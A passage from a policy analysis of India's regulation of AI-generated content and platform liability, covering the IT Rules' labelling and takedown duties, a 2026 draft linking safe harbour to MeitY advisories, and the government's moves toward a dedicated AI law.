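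The labelling rules therefore vary partly by size, as Kumar wanted, but only in social media services' duty to check declarations. A small image generator has the same labelling duty as a large one. None of the duties depends on an assessment of the service's risk. However, because the rules apply according to what a service can make, they cover standalone image generators, which Kumar and Thanugonda's test of user interaction would not.

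The deadline for takedown orders fell from 36 hours to three, regardless of a service's size or risk. This is the clearest departure from what Kumar and Thanugonda wanted.

In March 2026 MeitY published another draft, under which platforms would have to comply with its written advisories, directions and codes of practice to keep safe harbour. The ministry had often issued advisories, but ThePrint notes that no rule had made immunity depend on following them. The Internet Freedom Foundation called the draft "digital authoritarianism" and predicted that platforms would protect themselves by removing too much content. The law firm JSA (2026) sees one safeguard in the requirement that directions be consistent with the Act and the rules, which would let a company go to a High Court to challenge a direction that went too far.

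On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It followed an earlier advisory on deepfakes. After an outcry, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said on social media that the March advisory did not apply to startups, and a revised version issued two weeks after the original dropped the permission requirement. Advisories are not binding under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. But if the 2026 draft had been in force, a company that ignored the 1 March advisory would have risked its immunity, or had to persuade a court that the ministry had exceeded its powers.

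The draft has no threshold for size or risk. MeitY could limit an advisory to large platforms, as Chandrasekhar tried to do in his clarification, but the ministry would then decide each exemption. Kumar and Thanugonda wanted the thresholds defined in advance and reviewed periodically.

In August 2026, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quoted an official as saying that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Advisories remain in use, and they do not always disadvantage users. *Tell users about takedown notices* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 2 December that one advisory calls on platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation, though it does not cover blocking orders under section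 69A. Making that advisory binding would help users contest removals. This is a fair argument for the draft, but MeitY could put the same duty in an ordinary rule.

### Towards an AI law

During 2026, the government also moved towards regulating AI outside the IT Act. Nadkarni wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that officials were signalling a possible shift to AI-specific legislation. In July, the journalist Rakesh Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, thought existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks changed.

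On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, mainly on "safety related to AI use", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He was particularly concerned about deepfakes. He wanted a "techno-legal solution" because he thought legislation alone could not govern AI, and he expected industry to take the primary responsibility for tackling the risks. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists skilling and inclusivity as further topics. None of this indicates whether small companies would have fewer duties than large ones.

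Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further and told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that months earlier the government had said it did not yet need a law covering all sectors.

The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay, which came amid international concern about AI and encryption. The ministry's explanation is plausible because the models are changing fast, but they will keep changing, and the Digital India Act has shown how long a promised draft can take.

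Until the paper appears, nobody outside the government can tell how an AI law would fit with the IT Act. A separate law could impose duties on chatbot companies without classifying them as intermediaries, which would fill the largest gap in Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme. The two laws would still overlap, because a social network with a built-in image generator would come under both. Parliament would have to decide which law governs a fake picture that the network's system made and a user posted.
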